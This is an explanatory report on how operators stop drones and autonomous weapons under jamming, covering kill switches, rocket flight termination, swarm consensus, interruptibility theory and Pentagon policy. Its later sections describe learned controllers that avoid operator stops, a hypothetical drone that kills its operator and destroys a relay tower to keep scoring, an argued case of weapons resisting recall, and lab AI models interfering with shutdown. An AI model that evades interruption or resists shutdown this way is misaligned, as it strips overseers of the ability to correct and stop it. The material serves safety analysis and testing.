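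In bench tests, all eight air units responded within a fraction of a second, although some confirmations arrived late because the radios couldn't handle so many replies at once. The researchers then connected one unit to a drone that stayed on the ground with its rotors spinning. The flight controller lost power almost immediately, but the rotors kept turning for another 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate power supply. A drone flying at 100 km/h would travel about 70 m in that time.

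The researchers also drove an air unit to the far end of a field, 664 m away, where it still responded. The signal dropped out for up to a few seconds at a time until they adjusted the antenna. They did not test the switch on a flying drone.

### Destroying a rocket from the ground or from on board

Cutting power to a rocket's computer might leave its engines burning, so rockets usually carry explosives instead. In 2008, US launch rules required a destruct system that worked by radio command, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008). In a typical system of this kind:

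1. Radars and the rocket's own transmissions show a safety officer where it is and where it is heading.
2. If it threatens a populated area, the officer decides to destroy it.
3. A ground transmitter sends a command to arm the explosives and then a command to fire them. The receiver ignores the second command if it hasn't received the first.
4. The explosives break open the propellant tanks.

*Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (Parker, 2019) lists 10-kilowatt amplifiers among the ground transmitting equipment. The Range Commanders Council requires the signal to be at least 12 dB (about 16 times) stronger than the receiver needs. This margin protects against weak reception, but a strong enough jammer could still block the command.

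An autonomous system works without the command. Before launch, engineers load it with rules on where the rocket may go and how fast. In flight, an onboard unit works out the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit fires the explosives.

Jonathan O'Callaghan reported in Aerospace America that SpaceX first flew a Falcon 9 with an autonomous system in 2017. A NASA official told him that a person might take three to five seconds to decide, while an autonomous system needs milliseconds. A rocket travelling at 2 km a second would cover 6 to 10 km while a person decided. Parker notes that the time saved allows wider flight limits. An autonomous system also works beyond the horizon, where ground antennas have no line of sight to the rocket.

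### The loss of human discretion

People still decide whether to launch. According to Parker, they also check that the unit holds the right rules and that the range is clear, and investigate afterwards if something goes wrong. Scharre divides effective control of an autonomous system into predicting what it will do and correcting it when it fails. Autonomous termination relies almost entirely on prediction, because nobody can add a missing rule during flight.

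The past accidents O'Callaghan lists don't strongly support last-minute discretion. In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course immediately after launch. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, says China chose not to destroy it for fear of hitting valuable buildings nearby. It crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds.

In May 2017 a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it. The rocket was fine, and the company traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment. An autonomous system wouldn't have needed that contact. Electron carried a prototype of NASA's autonomous unit on that flight without relying on it, but by December 2019 it relied on NASA's unit to end a flight if necessary.

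In 2018, by contrast, an Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou, but still put both its satellites into orbit. A strict rule about position might have triggered its destruction and dropped debris on the town.

Rules on position and speed suit rockets because a dangerous rocket is usually off course. But an armed drone can attack the wrong building while staying inside its permitted area. An autonomous termination unit could have stopped the drones that strayed into Estonia if it had known their true position. Such a unit can't recognise a wrong target, so an armed drone still needs a person who can see what it is attacking and a link that carries the stop command.

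### Starship's delayed destruction

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched Starship on its first full test flight. The rocket went off course and began to tumble. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), wrote in its letter closing the investigation that the autonomous system issued a destruct command, but Starship broke up only after an "unexpected delay". O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds. The FAA placed it after the command, and SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected, although Fortune (2023) described the command itself as delayed.

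The explosives apparently didn't do enough damage. Elon Musk said the tanks took far too long to rupture and the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord, a tube of explosive. He also thought the thicker air at lower altitude had helped break up the rocket, so it isn't clear how much the explosives contributed. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but spectators might have been in danger if the failure had happened soon after lift-off.

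Only the last of the five steps of a stop failed. The Range Commanders Council says most test ranges accept up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the "termination action". Starship might have met that limit, since its detonators fired on command, even though it flew on for 40 seconds. A better measure would be the time from the command until the vehicle can no longer reach anyone.

The investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system. By mid-September SpaceX had begun installing a new termination system on the next Starship, according to its general manager, Kathy Lueders, whom O'Callaghan cites. Such a fix is hard to verify on the ground because engineers can test detonators and sample tanks, but can't destroy the rocket they are about to launch.

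### Why weapons in combat rarely carry one

Militaries put termination systems on missiles for tests but generally leave them off the same missiles in service. One reason is Strategic Air Command's old worry that an enemy might trigger the systems. A drone that crashes behind enemy lines adds to this risk because the enemy can take its receiver apart.

Weight matters mainly for small drones. NASA's autonomous unit weighs less than 1.3 kg, not counting antennas or explosives. A Reaper could carry that easily, but for a small attack drone it would be an extra load about as heavy as a spool of optical fibre. A relay and a small radio would be much lighter, and Marshall and Everson suggest ways to shrink theirs.

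The device may also fire by accident. In the earlier examples, 10 flights in 10,000 developed a fault. If a termination device fired accidentally on one flight in 1,000, it would destroy about one sound drone for every failing one it could stop. That may be a good trade for a drone with ten munitions, but it is a poor one for a drone with a single small warhead, especially if soldiers are depending on its attack.

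Debris from a terminated vehicle also has to land somewhere, so test ranges clear people from the area where it could fall. An army can't do that in a city, and even test ranges can't always be certain the area is clear. When officials destroyed an unarmed Minuteman missile that flew inland from California in 2011, they couldn't confirm whether anyone was below, according to Burton Catledge, an Air Force colonel there at the time. Nobody was hurt.

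These objections are weaker if the device disables the weapon and leaves the aircraft flying. The Range Commanders Council requires termination explosives to have a mechanical barrier, or another positive way of interrupting power to their firing circuits, so that they don't go off early. A drone could have a similar barrier between its flight computer and its munitions, and a separate receiver could close it. A false stop would then cancel one attack, and a reusable drone could fly home. But the device couldn't stop a drone from crossing a border, and a one-way drone would still hit something, though with less force if its warhead didn't explode.

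Militaries could require independent termination hardware only on weapons with high damage potential, starting with reusable drones that carry several munitions. US launch rules similarly base the standard for a rocket's safety system on the consequences of a foreseeable failure, as draft guidance from the FAA (2025) explains.

### Weapons that people can disconnect by hand

Crews on ships and bases have the simpler option of switching off a weapon by hand at a circuit breaker. The breaker has to cut power to the firing circuit directly, because a stop button that only sends a signal to the weapon's computer depends on the same software that may have failed. The breaker also has to sit between any backup battery and the weapon. Otherwise, a battery that keeps the weapon running when the ship loses electricity will also keep it running after someone opens the breaker.

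Someone also has to reach the switch in time. If a gun carries enough ammunition for 20 seconds of continuous fire, a sailor who needs 30 seconds to get to the breaker will arrive after the ammunition has run out. Disconnecting a missile launcher prevents the next launch but doesn't affect a missile already in the air.

### How independent the devices are

Each of these devices still shares something with the machine it is meant to stop, or with the people and equipment that watch it.

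| Device | Separate parts | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Army kill switch | Radio, battery, relay | A jammer that covers both its band and the drone's; an operator who can't see the failure |
| Rocket destroyed by radio command | Receiver, battery, explosives | Jamming; missing or wrong tracking data on the ground |
| Autonomous rocket system | Termination computer, explosives | False satellite signals; faults in shared sensors or power; a mistake in the rules |
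| Breaker on a ship or base | Switch, human hand | Backup power; fire or fighting that keeps people away |

Even a small overlap matters. Suppose a rocket has two termination units, each of which fails 1% of the time, and a share $\beta$ of those failures has a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is

$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If $p$ is 1% and the two units share no failures, both fail on the same flight once in 10,000 flights. If a tenth of the failures are shared, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. The Range Commanders Council requires the system to be at least 99.9% reliable, which allows no more than 10 failures in 10,000 flights, so a system with that many shared failures would miss the target.

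Two units running identical software can fail from the same fault. The council requires redundant units to have no credible software fault in common, and suggests a separate circuit that ends the flight if their processors stop working. Parker's equipment list for the autonomous system shows another overlap: the tracking sensors come with the vehicle's own battery and flight computer. A radio-commanded system can also lose tracking data from the vehicle, but the safety officer still has radar.

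Satellite navigation is the most serious shared weakness under jamming. Giving the termination unit its own receiver doesn't help, because a jammer or spoofer affects both receivers at once. The council therefore requires two independent sources of tracking data, with no gap longer than three seconds. On a rocket, inertial sensors can provide the second source, since the dangerous part of a launch lasts only minutes. A long-range drone flies for hours, and cheap inertial sensors drift too far in that time. Its termination unit would need a different second source, such as a separate camera and map.

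If the unit can't establish its position, it has to either end the flight or let it continue. The same choice arises when a radio-commanded system loses its link. The Army kill switch lets the drone fly on, whereas the Range Commanders Council allows receivers that end the flight when their signal is lost for too long. Designers can keep one broken radio from destroying a drone by making such a receiver act only if the ordinary control link has also failed, but a jammer that blocks both links would still bring the drone down.

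## Software that filters out a stop as interference

A stop command can get through jamming and pass every security check but still have no effect, because the machine's software treats it as interference. This can happen in groups of machines that guard against a compromised member, and in controllers that have learned by trial and error to finish a task despite disturbances.

### Networks that repair themselves

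In a self-healing network, the machines rearrange themselves when a link or a member fails. Zhu (2020), in *Control Challenges*, describes a method for mobile robots under jamming. At each step, the software chooses the robots' next positions to keep the network as well connected as possible after the worst link cuts it allows for. If an attacker cuts more links than that, the robots move to repair the damage at the next step.

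Extra paths between machines also give a stop command more ways to arrive. But the design is meant to keep a group working when a machine is missing, and an operator who switches one off removes it from the group. Suppose five drones are each searching one district, and the operator shuts down a drone that is about to attack a hospital. If the others treat the shutdown as a loss, they will take over that drone's district. They run the same software, so one of them may attack the same hospital unless the operator also cancels the task.

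### One stop among five machines

Machines in a group often have to agree on a number, such as a speed or an altitude, without a central computer. In the simplest method, each machine repeatedly averages its number with its neighbours'. One compromised machine can bring the whole group to any false value by reporting that value every time.

Resilient consensus prevents this by having each machine ignore extreme values. In a widely used version called W-MSR, designers choose a number $F$, the most compromised neighbours that any machine should be able to withstand. To agree on a speed, each machine repeats these steps:

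1. It collects the speeds that its neighbours report.
2. It discards the $F$ highest of the speeds above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. It does the same with the lowest of the speeds below its own.
4. It averages the remaining speeds with its own and adopts the result.

No machine has to work out which neighbour is compromised, which *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) counts among the method's main advantages.

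Suppose five quadcopters can all receive each other's messages and $F$ is 1. They are flying at 18 to 22 metres a second when the operator, who can reach only drone A, orders it to stop. A hovers and reports a speed of 0 from then on. The table shows what the others do in the first round.

| Drone | Own speed | Discards | Averages | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18 | 0 and 22 | 18, 19, 21 | 19.3 |
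| C | 19 | 0 and 22 | 18, 19, 21 | 19.3 |
| D | 21 | 0 and 22 | 18, 19, 21 | 19.3 |
| E | 22 | 0 | 18, 19, 21, 22 | 20.0 |

The other four also discard A's zero in every later round, so they settle at 19.3 metres a second and fly on. With plain averaging, all four would have slowed to less than 1 metre a second after 14 rounds.

The software has worked as designed. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) defines a non-cooperative robot as one that shares values it didn't compute using the consensus rule, and a drone relaying a human order fits that definition. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) states that in a sufficiently connected network, the normal machines are certain to agree on a value within the range of their own starting values, whatever the misbehaving ones send. Zero is outside the range of 18 to 22, so the guarantee that protects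 the group from a hijacker also prevents it from obeying the stop order.

### Steering a group that ignores outliers

If the operator reaches two drones, the stop works. With A and B both reporting 0, each of the other three discards one zero and includes the second in its average. All three slow to less than 1 metre a second after eight rounds. Usevitch and Panagou (2018) prove the general rule in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*: if the followers can't tell which machines are "leaders" relaying orders, the operator needs at least $F+1$ leaders. A group that can withstand three attackers can therefore also filter out three genuine stops.

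The operator needs more leaders if an attacker might have compromised some of them. Usevitch and Panagou show that the followers will still reach the leaders' value if the network is "strongly $(2F+1)$-robust", meaning that in any set of followers, at least one receives values from $2F+1$ or more machines outside the set. Up to $F$ of those machines may be compromised, and the follower may discard $F$ genuine values, which leaves at least one genuine value. The condition requires at least $2F+1$ leaders. One simulation had 30 machines, each receiving values from 15 others, with seven leaders and $F = 3$. Three of the leaders began to misbehave, but the normal machines still followed the other four to a value outside their starting range.

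Usevitch and Panagou call these properties "a two-edged sword" because attackers who compromise more machines than the designers allowed for could steer the group in the same way. In the five-drone example, two hijacked drones could stop the other three or drive them to any speed.

Another approach is to protect a few "trusted" machines especially well and have the others never discard values from them. Abbas, Laszka and Koutsoukos (2017) show in *Improving Network Connectivity and Robustness Using Trusted Nodes* that a few trusted machines can make resilient consensus work in a network with too few links for the ordinary method. In one of their simulations, a single malicious machine prevented agreement until they made one other machine trusted. According to *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (2023), the network can withstand any number of attackers among the ordinary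 machines if every ordinary machine has a trusted neighbour and the trusted machines are all linked to each other, directly or through other trusted machines.

For the five drones, with $F = 1$, the number that the operator must reach depends on how far the others can trust them.

| Drones relaying the stop | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Not recognised by the others, and one may be compromised | 3 |
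| Not recognised by the others, but all secure | 2 |
| Recognised and trusted by the others | 1 |

A trusted drone is also the best one for an enemy to capture, since whoever controls it can steer the rest. Small attack drones regularly crash behind enemy lines, so a relay that stays on its owner's side of the front would be safer to trust.

Trusting the leader doesn't help followers that are too far away to hear it directly. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (Yuan and Ishii, 2025) gives an exact condition for a single secure leader whose direct neighbours recognise it. The condition must hold after removing any set of machines that attackers might control. In the network that remains, every group of followers with no direct link to the leader must include at least one member with $F+1$ separate paths from machines outside the group. If a group has no such member, attackers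 can keep sending it the old speed, and its members will discard the new speed as extreme and never slow down. Relaying messages through intermediate machines makes the condition easier to meet. One small network in the paper needed either four more links or two-hop relaying to meet it.

Drones may not keep enough links to each other as they move. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a controller that restricts the robots' movements so that their network stays robust enough for leaders to steer them. This could conflict with a mission that requires the drones to spread out. In *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2019), each machine instead uses the latest value it received from each neighbour within a set period, so the links don't all have to work at once. However, a machine may then keep using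 a neighbour's old speed after that neighbour has stopped.

*Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) describes a method for groups in which some followers are out of the leaders' reach. A machine updates its value only when enough neighbours report that they are well connected to the leaders. Otherwise it keeps its old value. If the leaders sent a stop command this way, part of the group would halt while the rest carried on at full speed. Designers could improve on this by making each machine treat poor connection as a lost link and start its fallback behaviour, but a compromised machine could then cause false stops by misreporting its own connections.

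None of these results sets a deadline. Usevitch and Panagou prove that followers get ever closer to the leaders' value, and Yuan and Ishii that they come within some distance of it after a finite time. For $N$ followers, that distance can be as large as

$$\epsilon\,(1! + 2! + \dots + N!)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the designers set. With ten followers, this is about four million times $\epsilon$. Yuan and Ishii call the bound conservative, and actual errors should be far smaller, but it is no basis for promising that a swarm will halt within ten seconds.

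Designers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the stop command out of the averaging. If the drones pass on the operator's signed command unchanged, each one can check the signature and halt on a single genuine copy, whatever speeds its neighbours report.

### Stopping a thousand machines

Even without a filter, a stop that is reliable for one machine can be unreliable for a large group. If each of 1,000 machines independently receives a stop command with 99% probability, about 10 will miss it on average. The chance that all of them receive it is

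$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 0.004%. If each of the 10 carried one munition, they could still make ten wrong attacks between them.

Repeating the command solves this if the losses are random. After three broadcasts, each machine has a one in a million chance of having missed all of them, and there is about a 99.9% chance that every machine has received at least one. But if ten drones are behind the same hill, they will probably miss all three.

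The operator also has to find out which machines are still running. If 1,000 drones each sent a 200-bit confirmation over a shared 50 bit/s channel, the replies would take more than an hour. In the US Army's kill-switch tests, which involved only eight units, too many simultaneous replies delayed some confirmations.

Resilient consensus can help here if enough machines have already stopped. If 990 have stopped, a drone that missed the command will usually receive zeros from nearly all its neighbours. It discards a few of the zeros and follows the rest. The ten drones behind the hill are again the exception. If they receive values mostly from each other, they will treat the few zeros that reach them as outliers and discard them.

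### Controllers that learn to avoid interruption

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. Designers who want a drone to withstand jamming could train it in simulation with corrupted messages, lost video and gusts of wind, and reward it for reaching the target. If the corrupted messages include false stop commands and the reward depends only on reaching the target, the controller earns the most by ignoring every stop command, genuine or false.

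Forcing the drone to obey doesn't fully solve this, because the controller can learn to avoid situations where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives a small example. An agent can earn 1 point a step on a path where a human sometimes interrupts it, or 0.9 points a step where nobody does. Each step's points count half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the first path is worth $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, its value falls below 1.75, while the uninterrupted path is worth 1.8. An agent that treats interruptions as part of the task will therefore give up points to stay where nobody can interrupt it. A drone might similarly take a longer route behind hills that block the operator's signal.

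Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't prevent it from learning to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. To state this exactly, they separate what the agent has learned from what it actually does:

$$\text{actual behaviour} = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, which gives the probability of each action in situation $s$, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the behaviour that an interruption imposes, such as halting. $I(s)$ is 1 when there is a valid order to interrupt, 0 when there isn't, and can take values in between. $\theta_t$ is the share of such orders that take effect at time $t$. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some schedule in which $\theta_t$ rises towards 1 lets $\pi$ approach the best performance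 possible without further interruptions.

Under this kind of schedule, the agent must ignore some orders to stop while it learns, because constant interruption could keep it from exploring. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\ln t$. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of orders to stop. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a smaller constant reduces this share but lets the agent explore less. An armed machine should therefore do this learning in simulation.

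Whether a learning method is safely interruptible depends on how it values an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, $r$, and the estimated value of what comes next, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

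$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next situation $s'$, even if a human prevented the agent from taking it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, including a forced halt. Suppose a drone crosses open ground, where its best next action is worth 10 points, a halt is worth 0, and operators halt it half the time. Ignoring the reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$, Q-learning values the crossing at 10 and Sarsa values it at about 5. If a hidden route is worth 8, a drone trained with Sarsa will take that route, while one trained with Q-learning will still cross the open ground.

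Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it keeps exploring enough. They report that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but that a simple change fixes this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy-gradient methods, which engineers often use to train robots, with Sarsa. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together, which is harder because stopping one agent also changes what the others experience.

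The Q-learning proof assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. A crashed drone can't, although a simulation can reset it. More importantly, safe interruptibility removes a reason for the agent to avoid a stop, but its definition assumes that the stop order arrives and that something outside the learned policy enforces it.

### When a machine does better by asking

A safely interruptible machine is indifferent to being stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine would have a positive reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A human who always chooses well allows the action only if $U$ isn't negative, so the gain from asking is

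$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

where $E$ means the average over the robot's estimates. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some chance to both a good and a bad outcome.

For example, a drone estimates an 80% chance that an attack is worth 10 to its operator and a 20% chance that it would hit the wrong target, worth −30. Attacking at once is worth $8 - 6 = 2$ on average. Asking the operator first is worth 8, because the operator blocks the bad attacks.

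Operators also make mistakes. If the operator decides correctly with probability $c$, asking is worth $8c - 6(1-c)$, which exceeds 2 only when $c$ is above 57%. If the drone is 99% sure of its target, $c$ has to be above 97%. The machine therefore defers when its uncertainty about what the human wants is high enough relative to the human's error rate. A machine that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think deferring is always desirable, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone.

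Jamming undermines both parts of this condition. An operator with poor video makes more mistakes, which lowers $c$. Forged or garbled commands also make a stop less informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if switch-offs come at random, asking is never better than the better of the other two choices. If random stops blocked half of the drone's proposals, asking would be worth only 1, and the drone would do better to attack at once.

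The original paper represents the robot's uncertainty as a bell curve and human error with a formula in which worse mistakes are rarer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) concerns players who can't see everything. Jamming often puts an operator in this position. Suppose a drone's camera clearly shows a tank, but the video feed has failed for the operator, who would refuse permission to strike as a precaution. The refusal is sensible given what the operator knows, but a drone programmed to maximise value for the operator would do better by not asking.

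The model also depends on the machine's estimates being accurate. ARI warned that recognition software can report high confidence in conditions unlike its training, and an overconfident machine can see no reason to defer even when the operator's judgement would help. Suppose the drone reports 99% confidence when the true figure is 80%, and its operator is right 90% of the time. The drone calculates that attacking at once is worth 9.6 and asking the operator 8.9, so it attacks. At the true figure, attacking is worth 2 and asking 6.6.

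### Would autonomous weapons resist shutdown?

Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a weapon may resist a shutdown order if its software treats the order as interference with its mission. In their scenario, a situation calms down and commanders try to recall a unit, but its software determines that the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs", and the unit continues its mission. They criticise a draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons for neglecting this possibility.

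The argument is reasonable for software that chooses whichever action best serves its objective. If obeying a recall doesn't count towards that objective, nothing in the objective favours obeying. The evidence is much weaker. Colijn and Podar cite a theoretical paper from 2015 and describe an invented scenario, but they don't offer any test of a weapon. Their case for shutdown resistance is therefore too weak to support their conclusion that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons.

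The argument also doesn't fit most of the weapons described so far. As far as public descriptions show, neither terminal guidance nor the V2U's recognition network plans around the chance of a recall. Such weapons are more likely to miss a stop command because of jamming, a missing receiver or an ordinary fault. Resistance to being stopped is a more realistic concern for a controller trained with rewards over whole missions.

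The best-known story of a weapon resisting its operator describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to strike, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but Hamilton then said it was a thought experiment and the Air Force had never run it.

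The story's logic can be checked with invented numbers, though the story isn't evidence about any real drone. Suppose there are 100 missile sites worth 10 points each, the operator refuses permission for 20 of them, and destroying the tower loses the drone 50 points in time. The drone earns 800 points if it leaves the tower alone and 950 if it destroys the tower first. A learning method that counted refusals as lost points could discover this if the simulation let the drone attack the tower. If the drone used Q-learning and refusals overrode its actions instead of just withholding points, destroying the tower would lose 50 points and gain nothing.

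In laboratory tests, some current AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but these tests don't show how often a weapon's controller would do the same.

Developers could look for a milder form of this problem before using a learned controller in a weapon. They could train one copy with frequent operator stops and another with none, then compare how often each flies out of radio contact when an equally short route has good reception. If the copy trained with stops did so more often, it would have learned to avoid its operator, even if it obeyed every stop command that reached it.

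## What laws and military rules require when contact is lost

Government requirements partly determine whether designers build safeguards like these into a weapon. In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. That policy included a rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators, but the Pentagon left the rule out when it rewrote the policy in 2023.

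### The missing clause

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose and attack new targets if communications failed or became degraded. They could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This is close to what Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, calls fail-safe.

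The clause set only a default. A military could still have a weapon that searched for new targets after losing its link if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) dropped the clause on lost communications that was in the directive it replaced, and the department doesn't appear to have explained the deletion publicly. At a briefing in January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department had removed the word "control" from some passages because people kept asking what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch took notes at the briefing, but its review of the new directive doesn't mention the clause on lost communications. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) discusses the changes he considers most significant and doesn't mention the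 clause either. Because he was the original drafter, this is weak evidence that he thought the deletion harmless.

### Whether senior review does the same job

The deletion would be harmless if other parts of the 2023 directive made the clause redundant. Semi-autonomous weapons now skip senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Suppose a drone attacks approved targets while it has a link, and is designed to hunt for its own targets after losing it. The argument then runs:

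1. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
2. The drone does this whenever it loses its link, so it has an autonomous mode.
3. A weapon with an autonomous mode can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.
4. Three senior officials must therefore approve the drone before formal development and again before fielding.

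The 2023 directive also closes a loophole by defining "specific target group." The 2012 version let semi-autonomous weapons attack such a group if an operator had selected it, but didn't define the term. A manufacturer could have argued that an operator who told a drone to attack any tank of a certain model had selected a group. Under the new definition, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive.

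The two versions of the directive have much the same effect on a drone designed to select new targets after losing its link, but the 2023 version is weaker for a drone that does so by accident. Suppose a drone loses its link while following an army truck, smoke hides the truck, and the software locks on to a bus instead. Nobody intended an autonomous mode, so the drone still counts as semi-autonomous and does not have to go through the review. The 2012 clause arguably required a design that prevented the drone from switching targets, whereas the 2023 directive covers this only through a general duty to minimise failures. Testers could also check compliance with the old clause simply by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon attacked anything new.

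### Supervised weapons with nobody nearby

A second change, to the exemption from senior review, may matter more. Both versions exempt some supervised autonomous weapons, provided that they defend against attack and fire only at equipment, not people. The 2012 exemption covered only weapons defending a crewed base or aboard a crewed vehicle or ship, so someone was usually close enough to shut one down by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers networked weapons away from the base they defend, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre gives the example of putting Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, on an uncrewed vessel, which would previously have needed senior approval.

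A remote operator needs a link to supervise a weapon, but the directive has no specific rule for what the weapon should do when jamming cuts that link. It defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end its attacks before they cause unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon that its operators can't stop under jamming doesn't qualify as supervised, and so needs senior review. A manufacturer could reply that its weapon does let operators intervene and that the enemy's jammer prevents them from doing so. The strict reading fits the definitions better, but the Pentagon could remove the doubt by adding a sentence on link loss.

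### Requirements that pull both ways

Several other requirements in the 2023 directive affect whether people can stop a weapon.

| Requirement | How it helps a stop | How it falls short or hinders one |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else end it or get new input from an operator | Works without a link | The weapon can keep attacking until it reaches the limit |
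| Give operators clear procedures for deactivating functions | Makes a stop quicker to order | A jammer can block the order |
| Resist interference by unauthorised parties | Makes hijacking harder | Security checks may reject a genuine stop |
| Reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives | Covers failures that jamming causes | Allows some wrong attacks for the sake of the mission |

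Under the first requirement, a jammed weapon must end the engagement when it reaches its limit, because it can't get new input. Losing contact doesn't itself require the weapon to stop. If the commander allows two hours and a jammer cuts the link after ten minutes, the weapon can go on attacking for another 110 minutes. The 2012 directive limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the new wording that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography, although the new wording sets no maximum for either.

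The requirement on interference has shifted towards jamming resilience. The 2012 version required designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which describes a hijacking. The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon's operation, which also describes jamming. Human Rights Watch objects to the removal of "control" because the word covers both judging that a weapon should stop and physically stopping it.

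The last requirement comes from a new sentence in the definition of failure, which says that minimising failures doesn't mean taking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrong attacks but is useless. In the stopping rule described earlier, this means counting the loss from ending a sound mission, $L$, as well as the harm from a failing one. But the directive gives no figure for "acceptable", and the rule's result depends heavily on that figure.

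The directive also requires weapons to work as expected against enemies who take realistic countermeasures. Testers could apply this to the stop command by jamming a weapon's link and then ordering it to halt, but the directive doesn't specifically require that test.

### The waiver and the critics

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, the reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of four can do so. The current directive also drops the rule that a waiver couldn't remove the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. If senior review replaced the clause on lost communications, a waiver removes that replacement but not the duty to end an engagement that goes beyond its limits.

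Human Rights Watch criticises the waiver and several other features of the directive. Nobody has defined the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that weapons must allow. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons were robust and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they are. The directive doesn't prohibit any autonomous weapon outright, even one that targets people.

Its complaint about secrecy is the most relevant to link loss. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review, and the official at the 2023 briefing wouldn't comment on individual weapons. Outsiders could read in the 2012 clause what a semi-autonomous drone was supposed to do after link loss, but they can't know what three officials decided in private or whether anyone requested a decision.

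The directive can be defended on the grounds that it makes the review harder to avoid. Scharre points out that procurement staff must now document why a weapon is exempt, and that a new working group advises the services on which weapons need review. A weapon also needs a new review if its software, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially. That could be valuable under jamming, because a drone that was acceptable against weak jammers may spend far longer out of contact against strong ones. These changes improve the procedure, but they would reassure outsiders more if the Pentagon published how many weapons it had reviewed, which it could do without revealing how any of them works.

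### A new command for autonomous warfare

The 2023 directive can remain in force for up to ten years. The US advocacy group ARI described it as current policy in April 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions.

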